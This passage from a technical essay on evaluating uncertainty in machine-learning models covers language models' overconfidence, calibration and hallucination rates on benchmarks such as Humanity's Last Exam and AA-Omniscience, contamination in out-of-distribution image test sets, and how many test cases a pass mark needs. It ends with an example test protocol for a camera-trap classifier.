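*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of five language models, reports the worst results for stated confidence. The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities for the same answers. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was right 15.7% of the time. Its expected calibration error was 0.497 for token probabilities and 0.783 for stated confidence, which suggests that its stated confidence averaged about 94%. Rewording the request for a percentage didn't remove the overconfidence in any of the models. These averages exclude prompts on which a model too often failed to give a confidence that software could read.

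*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found smaller errors in the four models it tested. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because only the token probabilities had been recalibrated. Stated confidence still helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers recalibrated it too and controlled for the token probabilities.

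*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the source of the overconfidence inside the models. One direction in a model's internal activations predicted fairly accurately whether its answer would be right. Another direction controlled the model's stated confidence, and the two were almost unrelated (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). The researchers then adjusted the activations to align the stated confidence with the internal prediction, which substantially reduced the calibration error.

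In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state better-calibrated confidence moved most of its errors from high confidence to low confidence without making its reasoning less accurate. The model would have scored about the same on an accuracy benchmark before and after this training.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions whose results include both accuracy and calibration error. The table shows Scale AI's figures from 18 February 2026, as given in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column adds the two numbers. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, this sum is roughly its average confidence.

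| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

More accurate models generally have lower calibration error, with a rank correlation of about 0.81. But each model's accuracy and calibration error add up to between 80 and 96, and this sum shows no clear relationship with accuracy. It seems that every model's stated confidence was between 80% and 95% regardless of its ability, and that the better models had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy because they were right more often. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that they were better at judging their own answers.

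The accuracy and calibration rankings also differ near the top. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 11 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6, but its calibration error was 4 points higher.

Mistakes in the answer key could affect both columns. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partially replicated this finding. When the key is wrong, a model that is rightly 95% sure of an answer counts as badly overconfident.

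All these models now have successors, but newer results don't always include calibration. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, uses a revised set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond and scores only whether the first answer is right, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Wrong answers on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis does count wrong answers separately on another benchmark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which a language model had generated from authoritative sources. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it matches the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

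$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate's denominator is every question the model didn't get right, so multiplying the rate by 1 minus the accuracy gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. This makes it possible to calculate what each model would score under a stricter threshold.

The top three rows below come from the launch in November 2025. The others come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of 1 November 2026. Version 1.1 has different questions, so the two groups aren't comparable. The calculated figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

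| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) | Net score | Score at $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | −50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the current version, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. They resemble Models G and H. Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. Among answers that are either right or wrong, about 93% of Carbon's are right, compared with about 76% of Fable 5.1's.

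GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku also switch ranks, but for a different reason. Haiku's net score was higher because it answered far fewer questions. When it did answer, it was right about 42% of the time, slightly less than GPT-5's 44%, so a user had no more reason to trust an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5.

The most accurate model has repeatedly differed from the one with the lowest hallucination rate. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 as the most accurate, while Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. On the current version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its accuracy can't be much above 48%, or its net score would be in the top three.

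A low hallucination rate can also mislead, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score. Rates are also hard to compare between models because each model's rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, and those questions are probably harder for a stronger model.

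Artificial Analysis now includes both measures in its overall Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% for 1 minus the hallucination rate. For a model with 50% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, one more guess raises the index only if it has more than about a two-thirds chance of being right. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although models aren't told the threshold and get no credit for abstaining on HLE-Diamond.

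### When answer length affects both scores

Measuring uncertainty directly can also give misleading results. To calculate an AUROC for error ranking, researchers need to know which answers are right. Written answers rarely match the answer key exactly, so researchers often use an automatic measure such as ROUGE-L, which counts words shared with a reference answer. Such measures tend to mark long answers as wrong even when they contain the right fact. Long answers also have low sequence probabilities, so an uncertainty score based on these probabilities can agree with the measure of correctness just because both depend on length.

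Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 35 of each are right. Its uncertainty score is higher for long answers and depends only on length, so it contains no information about correctness and its true AUROC is 0.5. If the automatic measure marks 21 of the correct long answers as wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.71.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that AUROC rankings are systematically distorted when the correctness measure and the uncertainty method share a bias. They also tested seven correctness measures with eight uncertainty methods, four models and four datasets, and found that answer length distorted the results. The correctness measure least affected by length was the use of another language model as the judge.

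Kalai and colleagues warn that model judges sometimes accept a wrong but confident answer, which would favour models that guess. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its answer checks to a newer judge that agreed well with human graders. Most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than one point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. This is reassuring, but an average over many benchmarks could hide a larger change in one model's hallucination rate.

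### Do more capable models judge their own answers better?

Accuracy benchmarks arguably do validate the uncertainty of language models. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. A model with more knowledge also has more to check an answer against. The studies of internal signals also found that models contain information about correctness even when their stated confidence is poor, so developers may be able to train models to express it at fairly low cost.

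The best results on AA-Omniscience have also improved in both accuracy and hallucination rate. At launch, no model answered more than 39% of questions correctly, and even Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the more cautious models, had a hallucination rate of 26%. A year later, after Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that most models could already answer, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. The highest net score rose from 4.8 to 54.

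But higher accuracy has not always brought this improvement. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 points soon after the launch and had a net score of 13. Those figures imply that it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly, more than four-fifths of those it didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.1 is more accurate still, but its hallucination rate is about 69%, slightly above Grok 4's 64% a year earlier. The questions it fails are probably harder, which may explain some of the difference.

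Kadavath and colleagues' result concerns multiple-choice questions, where the model's uncertainty is in the probabilities it assigns to the options. On open questions, the model also has to put its uncertainty into words or abstain, and this seems to depend heavily on post-training. Fable 5.1 and Carbon are both among the strongest models available, but when they don't answer correctly, Fable 5.1 gives a wrong answer rather than abstaining more than two-thirds of the time, and Carbon does so about one time in nine.

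## Which test sets and pass marks would assess uncertainty estimates?

Artificial Analysis had to count wrong answers separately from abstentions to distinguish language models that guess from cautious ones. Testing any other uncertainty estimate also requires data and a score chosen for that purpose, and the right choice depends on how people will use the estimate.

### Known probabilities and repeated labels

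With synthetic data, a developer knows the true probability of every label because they draw the labels from a formula they wrote. They can then compare the model's predictions with the true probabilities at any input, including inputs far from the training data. This comparison can expose errors that cancel out in the expected calibration error (ECE). Osband and colleagues' Neural Testbed and Grefsrud and colleagues' points on a plane both work this way. But the results may not carry over to real data, and the formula may suit one method more than others, as Grefsrud and colleagues' straight-line log odds suited ReLU networks.

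Repeated human labels give a rough version of the same information for real pictures. CIFAR-10H contains labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 30 of 50 people label a picture "cat" and 20 label it "dog", the standard error of the 60% figure is about 7 percentage points. Such estimates are imprecise for one picture but useful across thousands. The average entropy of the labels also gives an estimate of the lowest achievable average loss, which single labels can't provide. Developers can also use the repeated labels to score joint predictions.

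Disagreement between people only approximates the true probabilities. If all 50 people labeling an image make the same mistake, the wrong label looks certain, and careless answers add disagreement about clear images. CIFAR-10H also contains only images like those in the training data, so it can't show how a model behaves on other kinds of images.

### Corrupted pictures and new places

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, to ImageNet images at five strengths each. A developer can measure accuracy, loss and calibration at every strength and see where each starts to worsen. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses a random sample of 10,000 images across the 75 combinations, or about 133 for each. The full sample is large enough for an overall average, but 133 images are too few to judge one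 combination. With 133 images in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 80% would have an ECE of about 0.09 by chance.

Artificial corruption may also represent real changes poorly, since software blur differs from condensation on a lens. If the developer trained the network on similarly altered pictures, the corruption is not new to it.

Natural shifts avoid both problems. WILDS is a collection of datasets whose test data come from different circumstances than the training data, such as camera traps in new locations or tissue slides from a new hospital. These sets test models on changes that really happen, but several things change at once, so a failure is hard to explain. They may also contain thousands of pictures from only a handful of new places.

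Calibration error can be much higher on images from a new source. In *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature to each of ten trained networks. With these temperatures, the networks' average ECE was 0.039 on test images from the collection used for training and 0.194 on 648 breast images from another collection. Without the temperatures, their average ECE on the breast images was 0.183.

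### New classes that are not new

Researchers who test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection distinguish near from far classes in different ways. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detection methods, near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also have an obviously different style. That distinction was hard to apply to ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) grouped the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Its near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-Hard, the closer of Vaze and colleagues' two sets of new classes. No single method was best on every dataset.

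Near-OOD inputs are then harder to detect by definition, but a test set can also be hard because some of its pictures are wrongly labeled as OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random pictures from each of the commonly used test sets for ImageNet. Many of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. Sometimes the classes overlapped. For example, a set of places included hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other pictures, a familiar object was in the background.

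Suppose a share $c$ of the unfamiliar pictures really contain known classes. A perfect detector would treat them like familiar pictures, so its measured AUROC would be

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c)\times 1 + c \times 0.5 = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

The last column applies this formula to the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

| Test set | Pictures with known classes | AUROC of a perfect detector |
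|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 |
| SSB-Easy | 53.4% | 0.73 |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% | 0.79 |
| Galil and colleagues' new classes | 38.2% | 0.81 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 |

A detector could exceed these limits only by missing known objects, so contamination penalises stronger models. In one test picture, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the test counted as a mistake. An older ResNet wrongly answered "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as a success.

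The contamination probably weakened the positive correlations between accuracy and detection in the earlier studies by Vaze and Galil, because it limited the better models' detection scores. It may also have contributed to the near-chance results at Galil and colleagues' hardest level. They sorted classes by the classifiers' confidence, so a class full of familiar objects would tend to end up among the hardest.

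Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid this problem. They chose 64 classes and inspected every picture themselves, using a transformer's five best guesses to remind them of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They removed doubtful cases and any picture in which an object from one of those 1,000 classes was even partly visible, leaving 5,879 pictures. A larger hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 pictures from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

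When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures from their sample of one older test set, the share of pictures that a transformer wrongly accepted as familiar fell by 25.6 percentage points with softmax confidence and by 33.2 with a distance-based detector. The contamination had therefore hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

A clean set still leaves out cases that may matter to users. If an unknown antelope stands beside a zebra, NINCO's rule excludes the picture because it contains a known class, but an ecologist would want to see it. NINCO also has only 92 pictures per class on average, so results for single classes are imprecise. Bitterwolf and colleagues added a set of artificial pictures meant to imitate problems such as a broken camera. Many detectors did badly on these, including some that did well on natural photographs.

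### Tuning on the test shift

Many detectors have adjustable settings, and researchers used to tune those settings on the same unfamiliar images they later used for testing. The reported results therefore show how well a detector can do when its developer already knows what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which the developer wouldn't know in deployment.

Zhang and colleagues set aside unfamiliar images for tuning, from classes that don't appear in the test. They also exclude test classes from the unfamiliar images that some methods train on. In the first version of OpenOOD, the classes in those training images overlapped with the test classes, so detection became ordinary classification of known categories.

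Using separate classes for tuning and testing doesn't entirely stop information about the test set from leaking into tuning. For ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the far-OOD test sets. A detector could adjust to the style of that collection and do better on it than on unfamiliar images from elsewhere. A stricter test would use different collections and different kinds of shift for tuning and testing.

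### Removing part of the training data

A developer can also create unfamiliar inputs by removing part of the training data. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, trained models to predict properties of materials after leaving out every compound containing fluorine, and then repeated this with iron. The correct values for the excluded compounds are known, so the team could compare the models' uncertainty with their errors. The table gives the average error in predicting formation energy, in electronvolts per atom.

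| Missing element | Error on familiar compounds | Error on missing compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 |
| Iron | 0.037 | 0.064 |

The two models were equally accurate on familiar compounds, but on the missing compounds one had 30 times the error and the other less than twice. The team chose these elements because earlier work had found that such models generalise to iron but not to fluorine. The result of such a test may therefore depend heavily on which region it removes. The test is also invalid if the model saw the missing material during pretraining.

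Dale and colleagues used the spread of several models' predictions as the uncertainty estimate and adjusted it to match the errors on familiar compounds. In the formation-energy test that left out fluorine, one adjustment method removed nearly all the miscalibration on familiar compounds. But these adjustments did not reliably improve calibration on the left-out compounds, and sometimes made it worse.

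The team then tested whether the estimates helped with active learning. They repeatedly added the most uncertain of the missing compounds to the training data and compared the result with adding compounds at random. For formation energy without fluorine, random choice did about as well or better until they had added a fifth of the available compounds. Calibrating the estimates generally didn't help. One of the two calibration methods multiplies every uncertainty by the same factor, so it can't change which compounds rank as most uncertain.

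This kind of test measures what a user gains from an uncertainty estimate, but the result also depends on the rule that turns the estimate into a decision. Always choosing the most uncertain compounds may select many similar ones, and a better rule might make better use of the same estimates. In some of the team's tests on another property with iron missing, choosing by uncertainty did beat random choice on average, though the margins of error overlapped.

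### Errors that cancel in the average

Even a large, clean test set can hide the kind of grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues found in image classifiers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, illustrate this with three clusters of synthetic points. The true log odds are 1 higher than the model's in one cluster, 1 lower in another, and the same in the third. Among points with 70% confidence, the true frequencies are then 86%, 46% and 70%. If the clusters are equally common at that confidence, the average is about 68%, so an ordinary calibration test would find an error of only about two points.

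Their method looks for such regions without knowing them in advance. It estimates

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is the model's confidence. A negative value means overconfidence. A small network learns to place inputs with similar errors close together, and the method averages the errors of neighbours. A penalty prevents neighbourhoods from becoming so small that the average only reflects noise. In the three-cluster example, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

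Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 language models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the worse of two regions had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the whole test set, and these regions contained 41% of the test cases on average. Temperature scaling lowered the overall error but often made the well-calibrated regions worse. The study covered only models without post-training, so the figures may differ for the models people normally use. Picking the worse region also exaggerates the gap somewhat, though the researchers checked their results with shuffled labels and different random seeds.

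When a developer knows which groups matter, such as night pictures or pictures from a particular camera, they can measure calibration in each one. They should define the groups by the input or the model's answer. Even a model with perfect probabilities can look miscalibrated when pictures are grouped by their true species, because the model didn't have that information. The pass mark also has to allow for the number of groups. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly fails a good model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false failure is 64%.

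### Matching the measure to the use

The same uncertainty estimate can serve several purposes, each with its own measure of success:

| Use | Measure |
|---|---|
| Weighing probabilities against costs | Calibration and loss |
| Sending doubtful cases to a person | Error rate among accepted cases, and coverage |
| Noticing new classes | Share of new-class inputs accepted |
| Choosing what to label next | Improvement over random choice |
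| Relying on many answers at once | Joint loss |

*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) studies networks with a supervisor, a component that blocks uncertain predictions and starts a safe alternative, such as stopping a car or asking a doctor. The network's accuracy matters only on the inputs the supervisor lets through. For this purpose, Weiss and Tonella require the uncertainty score to rise with the chance or severity of an error, but not to be calibrated.

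Hofman and colleagues found that the best measure for active learning was one based on whether the plausible models disagree about the most likely class. If one network gives a picture a 95% chance of showing a wildebeest and another gives it 60%, this measure is zero because both choose the same label, but mutual information is positive. In their detection test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, an ensemble's AUROC was 0.87 with mutual information and 0.78 with the disagreement measure. They caution that such results partly reflect the kind of shift in the test.

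Song and colleagues' ultrasound audit shows how these measures can conflict when researchers choose between models. They trained each of six networks ten times on 4,403 images in ten classes. Some networks used cross-entropy and others an evidential loss, and the full design also had components meant to handle unreliable inputs. They measured classification quality with macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. They measured error ranking by the average error rate among accepted cases as coverage varies, so lower is better. The unfamiliar images were fetal scans.

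| Network | Macro-F1 | Loss after temperature scaling | Error ranking (lower is better) | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, evidential | 0.790 | 0.427 | 0.083 | 0.960 |
| Full, cross-entropy | 0.789 | 0.373 | 0.052 | 0.948 |
| Simple, evidential | 0.778 | 0.443 | 0.088 | 0.961 |
| Simple, cross-entropy | 0.783 | 0.376 | 0.051 | 0.936 |
| Slim, cross-entropy | 0.789 | 0.368 | 0.049 | 0.940 |

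The networks classified about equally well. Those trained with cross-entropy gave better probabilities and ranked their errors better, while the evidential ones were better at detecting fetal scans. The sixth network, a partly simplified evidential one, performed similarly to the other evidential networks.

The team compared every candidate with the full evidential network and set the allowed differences in advance. A candidate passed on loss if the team could be 95% confident that its loss was at most 0.02 higher. They vetoed it for out-of-distribution (OOD) use if its AUROC might plausibly be 0.03 or more lower. All three cross-entropy networks passed on loss, but the simple and slim ones were vetoed for OOD use. The full one was not, so a network could pass on loss without being vetoed.

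The split did not recur on a second collection, where the unfamiliar images were lung scans. The simple cross-entropy network had the lowest loss, the best error ranking and the highest average AUROC of the three networks tested. But it only narrowly avoided a veto, with the lower end of its interval at −0.0295 against a limit of −0.03. Results varied too much between training runs for ten runs to be conclusive. The team also lacked patient identifiers, so the training and test data may have included images of the same patient.

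### How many cases a pass mark needs

A pass mark for ECE has to allow for chance. If a perfectly calibrated model has confidences near $p$, and $N$ test cases fall into $M$ equal-sized bins, then

$$\text{expected ECE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,M}{N}}$$

The table uses ten bins and a confidence of 80%.

| Test cases | Expected ECE of a perfect model | Value it exceeds 5% of the time |
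|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

With 1,000 cases, a pass mark of 0.02 would reject a perfectly calibrated model more than nine times in ten. With 10,000 cases, the same model would almost always pass, and a model overconfident by 3 percentage points everywhere would fail at least 99% of the time.

The precision of an AUROC for error ranking depends on how many mistakes the model makes on the test set. If the true AUROC is 0.85, a standard approximation for 1,000 cases gives a standard error of about 0.018 for a model that is 80% accurate and 0.054 for one that is 98% accurate. A more accurate model therefore needs a larger test set for the same precision.

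When failures should be very rare, a developer can count them directly, as in the breast-screening example. Finding no failures in 300 independent cases shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. But a good model can easily fail such a test. The table gives the number of cases needed to reach the same conclusion when the test allows some failures, and the chance that a model passes.

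| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The test cases must be independent. If 300 pictures come from 30 bursts of ten, and the model fails on either every picture in a burst or none of them, the test effectively has 30 cases. Finding no failures then shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%. The result also applies only to the distribution the cases came from, such as pictures from one park.

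### Can a finite list of shifts be enough?

A model could pass any list of tests, however long, and still fail on a shift the list omits. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They chose NINCO's classes by hand because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a model might encounter.

The tests can still rule models out. For example, a network that becomes overconfident after slight blurring is unsuitable for outdoor cameras. This is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't justify relying on a model that passes them.

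Random sampling can justify some reliance when the shift is of a known kind. If a park plans to install many cameras, the developer can choose 59 of the planned sites at random and test the model at each. If the model fails at none of them, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it would fail at fewer than 5% of all the planned sites. This claim would not cover a new type of camera or an unusual drought.

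Changes that nobody anticipated require checks after deployment. For example, people could label 300 randomly chosen pictures each month that the model accepted. This would reveal a common new problem, but only after the model had made some mistakes. Such mistakes are tolerable when counting animals but much less so in breast screening, where a radiologist should probably still check the results of a model that has passed only a finite list of tests.

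### A protocol for an image classifier

Suppose a park wants a network to label camera-trap pictures and send the doubtful ones to a person. The developer uses 5,000 labelled pictures to fit a temperature and set a confidence threshold that accepts about 80% of pictures. The developer then freezes all settings and runs the tests below on other pictures. The pass marks are examples for this case, and a different use would need different ones.

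| Test | Pictures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 10,000 from familiar cameras | At least 90.5% right |
| Calibration | The same 10,000 | ECE of at most 0.02 in ten equal-sized bins |
| Calibration by group | Groups of at least 1,000, such as night pictures | Average confidence within 5 points of accuracy |
| Error ranking | The 8,000 or so above the threshold | At most 214 mistakes in 8,000 |
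| New places | 200 from each of 59 new sites | No site with over 10% mistakes among accepted pictures |
| Corruption | The 10,000 with blur and darkness added | At most 6% mistakes among accepted pictures at any strength |
| New species | 2,000 of ten species missing from all training | At most 20% accepted |
| Camera faults | 300 from separate faults | None accepted |

Meeting the accuracy mark shows with 95% confidence that the network's true accuracy is above 90%. This mark is there to ensure that the network is useful, and the other tests assess its uncertainty. Likewise, at most 214 mistakes in 8,000 accepted pictures shows that the true error rate on accepted pictures is below 3%. A network with 90.5% accuracy makes 950 mistakes in total, so it can pass only if at least 736 of them are among the 2,000 pictures it sends to a person. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82, even if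 confidence orders the pictures no better than chance within either group.

The pass mark for new species depends on how common they are. If one picture in 200 shows a species the network doesn't know, accepting 20% of those pictures adds one mistake per 1,000 pictures. A park looking mainly for new species would need a much stricter mark. Testers should check these pictures for known animals before the test. They should also report each species separately, because the average acceptance rate can be low even if the network nearly always mistakes one new species for another species.

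The developer must not use the last four tests for any choice about the model, or train it on blurred or darkened pictures, which would make the corruption familiar. If the network fails and the developer retrains it, the next attempt needs new sites, species, faults and kinds of corruption. Otherwise, the developer gradually tunes the network to the test. Even with fresh pictures, repeated attempts weaken the evidence. If each bad network has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%.
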